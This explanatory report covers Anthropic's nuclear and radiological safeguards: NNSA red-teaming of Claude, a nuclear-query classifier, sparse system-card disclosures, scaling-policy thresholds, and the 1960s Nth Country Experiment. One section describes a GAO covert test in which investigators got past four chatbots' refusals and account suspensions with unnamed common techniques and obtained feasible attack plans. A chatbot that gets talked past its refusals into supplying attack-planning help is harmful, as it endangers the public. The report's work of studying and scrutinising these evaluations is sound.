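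An analyst can still prevent further help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a general procedure in which investigators review worrying activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts involved. The company has not described using this procedure in a nuclear case.

### Developments since August 2025

Anthropic does not appear to have published new performance figures for the classifier or announced a new version. It also has not said whether the classifier now covers all traffic. The clues come mostly from job adverts and documents about other subjects.

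The most useful evidence on whether the nuclear monitoring has continued is a July 2026 job advert, Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026). The analyst will read real conversations and decide quickly whether each is "benign research or a credible attempt at harm." They will also run the monitoring process for radiological and nuclear misuse and work with engineers to improve the models that detect it. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted the role among 32 openings at Anthropic that deal with dangers from explosives to fraud. Anthropic is offering at least $245,000 a year for someone to run the process, so the monitoring has probably continued in some form.

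The advert also suggests that the work has grown, because the analyst will cover both nuclear and radiological misuse. In 2025 Anthropic described the indicators and the test results in terms of nuclear weapons only. Salem's article mentioned dirty bombs, but Anthropic's post does not, and the published detection rate is not evidence that the classifier would recognize a conversation about one. Radiological misuse may well be harder to detect, because more of the relevant knowledge is in everyday use.

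The qualifications in the job advert include a degree in a physics or nuclear field, or comparable experience, but not a security clearance. The first person to judge a flagged conversation may therefore be unable to tell whether Claude's answers were right.

An earlier Anthropic advert, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, suggests wider ambitions. The job, whose title refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, was to develop classifiers that tell civilian nuclear programs from weapons development, and to build ways to measure nuclear uplift. The second task is notable because Anthropic said in May 2025 that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own. Unlike the analyst's job, this one called for experience with classified information, and the advert mentioned working with "highly classified nuclear data." It is unclear how much of this work concerned chatbot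 conversations. The duties also included detecting nuclear material with sensors, so the classifiers may have been meant for monitoring foreign governments rather than Claude's users.

No document shows that the nuclear classifier has begun to block. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions safeguards that prevent the model from performing certain tasks in dangerous fields "such as biology and cybersecurity," which could include nuclear weapons but doesn't name them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the copying of models and the building of advanced AI as the subjects that the earlier Fable 5's classifiers flag. The list omits nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that Anthropic still handles them separately, though a journalist's summary could have left out a minor item.

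Anthropic's reports on actual misuse don't describe a nuclear case either. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, groups its cases into seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear or radiological misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report is not a full count, but a serious attempt to build a nuclear weapon with Claude's help would surely have qualified. Anthropic therefore probably found none that it was free to describe. This could mean that hardly anyone is trying, that the classifier misses the people who are, or that the government prefers to keep such cases secret.

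## Whether a chatbot's nuclear knowledge adds to the danger

A classifier that detects people seeking weapons help is useful only if Claude could help them. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it argued that the physics behind power reactors can also be used to develop weapons, and that more capable models might give users "dangerous technical knowledge." It did not say that any Claude model had done so, and NNSA's findings remain unpublished.

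CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, quotes an October 2024 statement by Anthropic. The company recalled warning about a year earlier that frontier models might pose real risks in cyber security and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. It now thought the world was "substantially closer to such risks." The original period ran out around the end of 2026, but the warning covers fields that have little in common. A pathogen reproduces itself, whereas plutonium has to come out of a reactor, so Anthropic's published biology results provide almost no evidence about nuclear weapons.

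### What a chatbot could add

Someone designing a weapon from public sources has to find scattered facts, notice which of them are wrong and turn the rest into a workable design. A model can plausibly help with the search, perhaps cutting weeks of library work to an afternoon, because its training text covers far more physics and engineering than one person could read and it can pick out what is relevant to a question.

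A chatbot may also help users correct their errors. Unlike a textbook, it can point out a misunderstanding, check arithmetic and explain what went wrong. But chatbots also make mistakes, and a novice who needs the help will have trouble noticing them.

Making a weapon work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and watching others do it, and rarely write down. In weapons work this includes engineering skills and the judgment of senior colleagues who review a proposal, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents. Language models learn from text, so they should be weakest here, and they cannot give a user practice at machining a difficult metal. They may still help, because people record some of what they learn in manuals and in forum posts about what went wrong, and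 a model can help a user troubleshoot a fault as it happens.

All of this help should grow as models improve. Even if NNSA found nothing alarming in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, that would be weak evidence about a model released two years later, so there is good reason to keep repeating the tests.

### The shortage of material

The basic physics of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old. Nine countries have the weapons, and all of them built their first without help from a chatbot. Most would-be builders lack plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The National Security Archive calls access to these fissile materials "the most significant barrier to nuclear proliferation."

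History supports this view. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Technical knowledge has spread widely since then, yet the number of nuclear powers is still well below 15. Treaties and alliances are part of the reason, but if design knowledge had been the main obstacle, many more countries would have nuclear weapons by now.

Knowledge still matters when material is scarce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a terrorist group has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing enough material and, if it does, a one-in-ten chance of building a working weapon. Its overall chance is one in 10,000. If a chatbot doubles the chance of building a weapon from stolen material, the overall chance also doubles, to one in 5,000. Scarcity keeps the absolute increase small but does not change the proportional increase. Whether the increase is worth guarding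 against depends on how much weight one gives to a very unlikely event that could destroy a city.

A state, by contrast, would make the material instead of stealing it. In principle, a chatbot could help with that bottleneck by answering the thousands of engineering questions that come up when people build and run an industrial plant. Few of those questions would look like weapons questions, so NNSA's indicators might not catch them. But a government that can pay for such a plant can also hire engineers, so a chatbot would add less.

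Some critics think the subject gets too much attention. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that debate about unconventional weapons has become "so fantastical as to be unserious," while states such as Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran went on developing and using such weapons with little review by US leaders. Their example of AI hype is biological, but their argument about priorities also applies to nuclear chatbots, since the government has few weapons experts and questioning Claude takes time they could spend on North Korea. However, Arnold and Mauroni also propose better-defined collaboration with the private sector, and the NNSA arrangement is at least an attempt at that.

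Heidy Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. In an article posted by the AI Now Institute, she says the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its products can do now, including ordinary errors by chatbots. She also objects, more pointedly, that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That objection depends on the assumption that a model without secrets cannot be dangerous. The US government tested a similar assumption about people in the 1960s.

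### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested its first bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country," meaning whichever states came next. Nobody knew how much secrecy would slow them down. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore began testing whether physicists without access to classified information could design a bomb.

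The laboratory chose two young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. According to the National Security Archive, their task was to produce a "credible" weapon design with a "militarily significant" explosive yield, large enough to change a small country's standing in foreign affairs. They could read anything in the open literature and ask the laboratory for unclassified computing and technical support, but had to avoid all contact with classified information.

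They nevertheless needed Q clearances, because under the born-secret doctrine the laboratory had to clear them to know their own ideas.

An informal committee supervised the work and communicated with the designers only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might reveal that an idea was correct. NNSA faces the same problem when it reports to Anthropic, since its feedback could confirm which of a model's answers are right.

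The laboratory had planned for the project to take one year, but the designers submitted their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967, laboratory experts assessed the design on paper in a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden then briefed the CIA, the State Department and others in government until the summer of 1968, in the style of a television news program.

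The Department of Energy partly declassified the laboratory's summary report in 1995, but censors removed the major conclusions and most of the technical content, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). The surviving part of the official verdict comes from James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report. He said when introducing the briefings that just two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the designers had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded.

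### Would the design have worked?

If Frank was right, three newcomers overcame the secrecy around weapon design in about three years. That would greatly weaken Khlaaf's objection, because a model that could reason as well as they did could be dangerous without access to secrets. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the evidence supports Frank's claim. He points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that the uncensored parts of the summary show only that the designers themselves believed their weapon would work.

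The laboratory's reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, were less impressed. They checked the design with computer programs that the designers did not have, and their calculations disagreed with two of the designers' figures. They also thought the designers were overconfident about the yield they predicted. Parts of the text around these remarks are deleted, so readers cannot tell whether the disagreement was minor or fatal to the design.

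For a long time, the main evidence of the design's success was Dobson's memory of a conversation. He told journalists decades later that Frank had taken the designers aside and said their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang," on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein calls the phrase fairly empty and guesses that the yield would have been no more than a few kilotons, if any.

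Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 strengthen the case that the project succeeded. They include Frank's introduction and a 1960s State Department notice that credits the physicists with "a workable nuclear weapons design." The notice is weaker evidence than Frank's statement because the official who wrote it had learned about the project from one of the briefings. Frank was an experienced weapons designer who had seen the full assessment, and he was speaking to officials who held clearances. But he had managed the project himself, and he doesn't define success in the uncensored passages.

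The two readings may be closer than they seem. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, and a yield of four or five kilotons would be of the same order of magnitude. That would fit Frank's remark and nearly fit Wellerstein's guess. It seems likely that the design would have exploded, but much less likely that it would have performed as its designers predicted.

Wellerstein's second objection, which does not depend on the yield, is that the physicists never built anything. The report's own cost estimates support him. The plutonium would have been the major expense. A typical estimate for the reactor and processing plants was $60 million, or roughly $600 million in today's money, and running them would have taken several hundred people and about $10 million a year. If "several hundred" means 300, the whole design effort equaled about 1 percent of one year's labor at the plants. A chatbot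 that did all the design work for free would barely change the budget.

### What the experiment implies for a chatbot

The designers' skill matters as well as their labor, because they were hard to replace. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. According to the National Security Archive, he explained that the laboratory hired selectively, that it chose its postdoctoral researchers even more selectively, and that these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A chatbot that saved a gifted physicist some time would change little, but it might matter most if it could raise a mediocre physicist to their level, because that would greatly enlarge the pool of people who could attempt a design.

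If the design was badly flawed, however, that suggests secrecy still protects information that a more capable chatbot would not automatically supply. Wellerstein argues that American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had calibrated their equations against thousands of test explosions. Neither an outsider nor a model trained on public text has that data, however well the model reasons.

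How confident a builder must be in a weapon also depends on who is building it. A state that wants to deter its neighbors needs a weapon that works, but terrorists could do terrible damage with an explosion far smaller than the one the Livermore physicists aimed for. A designer willing to accept a smaller explosion would not have taken on the same problem. The physicists chose the harder of two basic designs partly because they found it more interesting, and they admitted that the other would have taken much less time. Wellerstein therefore considers the experiment a poor guide to terrorism. Selden thought a terrorist group could certainly manage a weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources," but most terrorist groups don't meet those conditions.

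In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his design, as CITP recounts. Admirers cite Phillips as proof that designing a weapon is easy. Nobody built his device, however, and skeptics at the time objected that people were placing confidence in an untested design.

The most telling detail for chatbots may be that the government's reviewers withheld the list of books and articles the Livermore physicists had read, although every item on it was unclassified. A reader could find each item separately, but the list would show which ones mattered. The reviewers evidently thought this selection was worth protecting, and language models are good at selecting from large amounts of open text. The reviewers may have been too cautious. The National Security Archive thinks they probably withheld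 too much from one of the two reports and has appealed, arguing that they withheld facts already released in the other.

### Radiological devices

The argument from scarce material is much weaker for dirty bombs, because an attacker might steal a radioactive source that is in ordinary use. The first probability in the earlier calculation is therefore higher, so any increase in the second has more effect on the total.

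A radiological attack requires less secret knowledge than a nuclear one, so there is less for a chatbot to reconstruct. A chatbot would probably help a would-be attacker most with planning. That kind of help is more ordinary than help with weapon design, and harder to tell apart from answers to legitimate questions about radiation safety. The damage would be far smaller than that of a nuclear explosion, so a chatbot might raise the likelihood of a radiological attack by more than that of a nuclear one and still add less to the expected harm. NNSA tests for both, but a single summary of "nuclear and radiological" risk could hide a large difference between them.

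### The government's covert test of four chatbots

The best recent evidence on whether chatbots help attackers plan comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In the spring of 2026, its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four chatbots produced feasible information for an attack. Two of the scenarios involved a vehicle bomb and two involved an attack on the electrical grid, but none was nuclear or radiological.

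The investigators chose the platforms from surveys and web-traffic data and randomly assigned two to each scenario, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained what they wanted from each platform in under 12 hours. They then checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO withheld the prompts, the evasion methods and the names of the platforms that produced each result.

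The investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience, as well as the chatbots, to make the plans. The plans also had flaws. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, physical barriers that the chatbots overlooked, and an attack date that did not match the event it was meant to coincide with.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests, and they raised different objections:

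- Anthropic said GAO had set no baseline without a model, and so had no measure of uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. It also objected to comparisons between platforms that had faced different scenarios. In its letter, which Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes, it asked for enough detail to reproduce the results.
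- OpenAI complained that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had. It reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals. It conceded that three of the original responses fell short of its policies. GAO did not independently verify the rerun.
- Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier versions of Gemini, and described the checks it makes before releasing a model.
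- SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates accounts according to risk, and that the paid American accounts GAO used counted as lower-risk than free or foreign ones.

GAO accepted much of Anthropic's criticism. It agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that readers could not use them to rank the platforms. It also said a controlled comparison with ordinary internet searches would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's public summary, which claims that the chatbots turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months." The investigators timed the work done with chatbots, but they do not appear to have timed anyone doing the same job without one.

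The tests still give some reason for concern. GAO says the information "wasn't new," so the chatbots helped by collecting and synthesizing it. A model without secrets could give a weapon designer the same kind of help. The tests also show that determined users can get past a chatbot's refusals, which strengthens the case for monitoring conversations as well. But a vehicle bomb requires no rare material or secret science, and GAO could find outside experts to judge the plans. A radiological attack resembles that scenario more than a nuclear weapon does, but only loosely.

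Measuring nuclear uplift directly would require a trial like Anthropic's biology experiment, in which one group had Claude and the other did not. Livermore in effect ran the group without AI in the 1960s. To add a group with AI, a laboratory would have to get security clearances for its volunteers, as Livermore did, and have weapons designers grade the results. The trial could not take three years, as Livermore's did, because AI companies replace their models every few months. The organizers would have to break the problem into short tasks and then judge how much closer a gain on each task brings someone to a weapon.

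## What the public is told about the results

NNSA has questioned Claude for two years and presumably has some evidence of how much the model could help someone build a weapon, but neither the agency nor Anthropic has published a finding about any model. The main public statement is a short passage in the system cards that accompany new models. This passage barely changed until February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, and the table of contents in its system card lists no section on the subject.

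### Five sentences

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has five sentences on nuclear and radiological risk in about 150 pages. As in the May 2025 card, Anthropic states that it runs no internal tests for this risk and that it partners with NNSA, which gives it high-level feedback. The company wrote, "We do not publish the results of these evaluations," and added that the results inform the safety measures it develops with NNSA. The last sentence praises the partnership.

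In February 2026, Anthropic printed the same five sentences in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, changing only "U.S." to "US." In both cards, Anthropic refers to NNSA's evaluation of "our AI models," so readers can't tell whether NNSA had tested the model they were reading about. Anthropic could have used the same wording even if NNSA had found something alarming in Opus 4.5 or had never received Opus 4.6.

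Anthropic was more specific about Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in August 2025 as a small improvement on Opus 4. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) says the company "did not conduct new pre-deployment evaluations with external government partners" for this model. NNSA is such a partner, so it presumably did not test Opus 4.1 before its release.

The addendum also contains the closest thing to a nuclear result in these cards. Anthropic had an AI model play difficult users in 1,160 simulated conversations with each model under test, and the scenarios included attempts to get help acquiring nuclear weapons. Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25 percent less often than Opus 4. The test measured Claude's willingness to help, not the quality of its help. An AI model did the grading, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for the nuclear scenarios.

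Biology gets very different treatment in the same documents:

| Model | Date of card | Nuclear and radiological risk | Example of a published biology result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | NNSA partnership described, no results | Weapon-acquisition plans scored 2.53 times as high with Claude as without |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No results, no new government tests before release | 0.48 on unusual biology problems, against 0.47 for Opus 4 |
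| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Five sentences, no results | 0.48 on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Same five sentences, no results | People with Claude did about twice as well in a creative biology trial |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | No section | 0.59 on the same virology questions |

Many of these figures come with a human comparison, a threshold set by Anthropic and the name of the outside firm that helped write the test. The company also reports awkward findings. In its system card for Opus 4.6, it conceded that the model had largely saturated its automated biology tests, so they could no longer rule out the more dangerous capabilities. Expert red-teamers found that the model offered plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence.

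Published results can also be corrected publicly. In the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic disclosed that it had misreported two scores in the Claude 4 card. The scores came from a test of whether models can evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. If NNSA made a similar mistake with a nuclear score, the public would not see the correction.

Even so, the biology figures are mostly the company's account of its own product. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's new risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting." Outsiders cannot rerun tests whose questions are private, but they can compare one model with the next and dispute the thresholds.

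Chemistry is closer to the nuclear case. Anthropic ran no specific chemical evaluations of its own for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, saying that it prioritizes biology. A system card can therefore lack results on a subject for reasons other than secrecy law.

### The narrower thresholds of 2026

Until early 2026, Anthropic judged new models against thresholds that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. The higher threshold, CBRN-4, was for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross this threshold, but called the judgment "less clear" than it would like.

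That conclusion formally covered nuclear weapons too, but the evidence for it came from biology. At one point in the card, Anthropic even described CBRN-4 as lifting a second-tier state's bioweapons program to the level of a first-tier one. It also attributed part of its uncertainty to restricted access to information, which limited its understanding of who the threatening actors are and what they need.

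Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect on February 24, 2026. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third concerns sabotage by AI systems, and the fourth AI that automates research in important fields. Anthropic lists "weapons development" among those fields, so the fourth threshold could in principle include nuclear design, but the company said its evaluations would for now cover only AI research.

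The policy's introduction explains other changes at length. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, because the overall danger depends on several companies. It also wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, which is a reason to keep the list of risks short but does not explain why it omits nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published under the new policy, comes a little closer. In an appendix the company lists its criteria for choosing which threats to study:

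- The potential damage is both large and likely.
- AI clearly adds to the danger beyond what other technologies already do.
- The scenario survives comparison with history, so attacks that have been rare or less damaging get lower priority unless AI gives a specific reason to expect a change.
- Some other factors also count, such as whether work on one threat helps with others and whether the threat would give early warning.

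These criteria could support either decision. Terrorists have never used a nuclear explosive, and a state's production plants are hard to hide, which argues for a low priority, but few events would do more damage than a nuclear attack. Anthropic does not apply the criteria to nuclear weapons in the appendix, and neither the appendix nor the report's summary mentions NNSA. The omission is therefore not evidence that NNSA found Claude harmless or that the testing had stopped.

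In July, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 applied the new weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 ("CB" stands for "chemical and biological"). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had taken effect two weeks earlier. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold for novel weapons since February. In the card, it asks whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit, rather than whether it could significantly help such a team, as in version 3.0. The same question would suit nuclear weapons, but Anthropic asks it only about chemical and biological ones. Opus 5 was therefore released without even the nominal nuclear verdict that earlier models had received. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 also does not name nuclear weapons among its examples of dangerous fields.

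Some of Anthropic's published rules still cover nuclear risk. Shortly before California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, the company announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It describes how the company assesses and reduces several kinds of threat, including radiological and nuclear threats, and sets out tiers of model capability for these risks. The Opus 5 card refers readers to this framework for the company's legal obligations.

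Nuclear risk is therefore missing from the thresholds of the voluntary policy but present in the document the law requires. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models improve and competition grows. Its own nuclear commitments are a fair example of why such a law helps. However, a framework describes how a company intends to assess a risk, so readers still need the results to know how an assessment came out.

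### What an outsider can check

Both parties have confirmed that tests took place. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official quoted earlier, also told Axios that her agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation." She was describing NNSA's role and did not discuss its findings.

It is harder to confirm that the testing kept up with new models. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* reports that Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that NNSA had been red-teaming "successive Claude models" and providing feedback. She did not name the models in that statement. Her account is credible, since NNSA could easily contradict it, but it comes only from Anthropic.

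No outsider can verify that a model passed, and neither Anthropic nor NNSA has publicly claimed that one did. A pass would also mean little unless the public knew what standard was used. In its own weapons evaluations, Anthropic compares results with what people could do using the tools available in 2023. If NNSA compares Claude with today's search engines and rival chatbots, the same answers would count as less uplift. A public finding of "no significant uplift" would need at least a sentence explaining what Claude was compared with.

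It is also unclear how the results affect release decisions. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a process in which one internal team reports on the model's capabilities, a second critiques the report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The evidence includes third-party assessments, and the company says it relies on partners for those on nuclear weapons. NNSA's guidance may well have reached the decision-makers, but the only use Anthropic states for NNSA's results is developing safeguards, which can continue long after a release.

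When Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 precautions to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it cited better scores on "some proxy CBRN tasks" and reports from outside red-teamers that the model behaved differently from any they had tested. It did not name the red-teamers in that explanation, so NNSA may or may not have been among them. It is also unclear from the scores whether any of the tasks were nuclear.

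Anthropic's release of a model probably means that NNSA found no extreme danger in it. The release is only weak evidence against milder concerns, because the cooperation is voluntary and nothing in the public record gives NNSA a veto.

### The case for silence

A published result could help an attacker even if it contained no weapons information. Suppose NNSA announced that one Claude model had exceeded a threshold that its predecessor had not. Someone with access to both models could ask them the same questions and compare the answers. Most of the differences would be irrelevant, but the attacker would have much less to search through. Results by topic would help an attacker more, since they would show which subjects NNSA thinks are worth testing and where Claude does well.

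Publishing only passing results would still let people infer a failure. If Anthropic announced that five models in a row had passed and then said nothing about the sixth model, people would guess that model had failed.

The company could blur the signal by withholding some passes at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten fails, and that Anthropic stays silent about every failure and about half of the passes. It would then be silent about 55 percent of models (10 percent failures plus 45 percent passes), and the chance that one of these had failed would be:

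0.10 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.18

Silence would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of failure from 10 percent to 18 percent, rather than to near certainty. But the public would also lose half of the reassurance, and Anthropic would have to explain a policy that looks very odd.

Delaying the release of test results has limited value. NNSA could release its findings about Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. The public would learn little about current models from a good result, while a bad one would suggest that newer models have at least as much nuclear and radiological knowledge.

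These arguments are stronger for topics and individual answers than for a single overall verdict on a model. Learning that the newest Claude had failed would give an attacker a reason to use it, but he would probably have tried the newest and most capable model anyway. The verdict would mainly make him more confident that the effort was worthwhile, which matters more for a long project than for a casual attempt.

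Anthropic covers nuclear and radiological weapons in a single paragraph and says it limits its reporting to protect "sensitive nuclear information." That reason does not clearly apply to the radiological results, because much of the knowledge relevant to a dirty bomb lies outside Restricted Data. There may be good safety reasons to withhold those results too, but Anthropic has not given any.

Anthropic published the 96 percent accuracy of its nuclear classifier, a favorable figure for the safeguard, but the public has seen no figure for the danger the classifier is meant to address. This selective disclosure makes it difficult to answer critics who think the danger is imaginary, or to tell whether they are right.

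### Forms of limited disclosure

The easiest improvement would be to publish the basic facts of each test: which model NNSA tested, whether it did so before release, whether the model still had its safety training, and roughly how long the experts spent. Anthropic promised in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to publish key evaluation materials "with sensitive information removed," and a date or a model's name is probably not sensitive. The company already gives this kind of detail for other government testers. The Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards each have a section on red-teaming with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and the admission about Opus 4.1 shows that the company can also report when no government test took place.

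When Anthropic has to leave out a fact, it could note the omission. The table of contents of its February risk report includes an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]." Readers learn only that the appendix exists, but that is more than they learn about any NNSA test of a recent model.

Anthropic could also test related but harmless skills, as it has tried in biology. The security firm SecureBio wrote questions about engineering harmless organisms, and Anthropic published the scores. The company warned that it did not know what level of danger a score represented, and that a model could cross an important threshold unnoticed if its scores rose slowly. A nuclear version could use the basic physics that DOE presumes to be open. It would have the same weaknesses, and it would miss whatever NNSA considers important but cannot disclose. None of the cards described here contains such a test.

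No one has tried issuing a pass or fail statement for nuclear weapons alone. The old CBRN-4 verdicts came closest, but readers could not tell whether NNSA's work had contributed to them. It would be clearer if NNSA made the statement itself, in a fixed form and on a fixed schedule, so that neither the wording nor the timing revealed anything. The agency would still have to decide what to do when a model failed.

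A reviewer could also see the evidence and report publicly on whether the conclusions are sound. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy includes such a procedure for risk reports, though the company calls the procedure an experiment. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must not disclose confidential information, including national security information, but can say whether the redactions seem reasonable.

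That procedure would be of little use here, mainly because Anthropic does not have NNSA's detailed results and so cannot show them to anyone. Anthropic also has to use the procedure only when a heavily redacted report covers models that could dramatically speed up research, and it judged in July that Opus 5 was not such a model. If NNSA agreed to share the information, a reviewer could confirm which models NNSA had reported on and whether Anthropic acted on the guidance. To judge the quality of the tests, the reviewer would have to have a clearance, a need to know and an invitation from NNSA, and no such review is on the public record.

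NNSA could also send a classified report to the congressional committees that fund and oversee it, and release a short public summary. No public document shows that NNSA has done this for the Claude tests, although a classified report could exist without outsiders knowing. GAO's covert test of four chatbots is a partial precedent, since GAO published its overall finding but not which platform produced which result. NNSA could withhold names in this way only if it had findings on several companies' models.

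Developers can share information with each other, rather than with the public, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic promised in August 2025 to share its approach to the classifier there, and the forum's nuclear program aims to develop a common understanding of threats, evaluations and safeguards. The forum already circulates a virology test among the major companies. A shared nuclear test could include only questions that people without clearances may read, so it would leave out the part of the testing that only NNSA can do.

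In June 2026, Anthropic outlined legislation that would require developers of the most capable models to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish their findings, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026). Congress would have to write an exception for nuclear findings, since a company cannot publish results that NNSA does not share with it. But an agency with cleared staff could read the full results and delay a release without explaining exactly why.

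## Which models are tested, and the 2026 dispute with Anthropic

The public record names only two models that NNSA has tested, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both under a voluntary arrangement with Anthropic. From October 2024 to June 2026, NNSA also had instructions from the president to build a broader program that could quickly test models from any developer.

### The 2024 mandate

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) divided the testing of frontier models between departments. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyber security, biology, chemistry and models' ability to act on their own. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to DOE.

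DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, had 120 days, until February 21, 2025, to "seek to develop" a capability for rapid, systematic testing of nuclear and radiological risk. That was close to the planned end of the Claude pilot. Biden gave the National Security Agency a firmer instruction on cyber attacks, telling it to develop a testing capability rather than seek to develop one.

The memorandum describes the intended facility in more detail than NNSA or Anthropic has ever given about the Claude tests. DOE was to provide:

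- infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and classified information about threats;
- automated evaluations, with regular updates;
- an interface for human red-teamers;
- technical and legal arrangements for bringing in models quickly and securely, whether they were government models, a company's private models or open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or alter them.

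It is still unclear whether the network that held Claude in 2024 was approved for Restricted Data, but Biden clearly wanted one that was.

By April 22, 2025, the 180-day deadline, DOE also had to complete initial evaluations of "a frontier AI model" within 30 days of NNSA receiving it at a suitable classification level. The 30 days ran from the model's arrival on a classified system, not from its public release. If a developer delivered a copy four months after release, NNSA could meet the 30-day limit and still finish five months after the public got access. Because the requirement referred to "a" model, on the narrowest reading DOE could have met it by evaluating one version of Claude and no other company's models.

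Biden instructed NNSA to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve their performance. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can make a model better at one subject or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The instruction is the best sign that NNSA later tested modified versions of Claude as well as the ordinary one, though it does not prove that anyone carried it out.

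DOE also had to report to the president by July 21, 2025, and at least once a year after that. Each report would summarize every nuclear and radiological evaluation from the previous 12 months, comment on whether the test methods were good enough, and recommend any corrective action. This could include steps to prevent unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data, so the drafters evidently thought testing might reveal a secrecy problem as well as a weapons risk. If DOE met its deadlines, at least one report on Claude reached the White House in 2025. Neither DOE nor the White House appears to have published one.

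Under another rule, if any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the AI Safety Institute was to be the government's main channel for telling the developer. NNSA had been giving Anthropic feedback directly since before the memorandum, and Anthropic's later system cards describe the same direct contact. NNSA may never have found anything serious enough to trigger the rule, or both sides may have kept using their existing channel.

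### What replaced it

In early June 2026, President Trump used *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to rescind Biden's memorandum and the guidance issued under it. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House complained that the old memorandum had burdened agencies with ideological mandates and left the military dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint concerns the testing of AI models for nuclear knowledge, which seems to have lost its mandate as a side effect.

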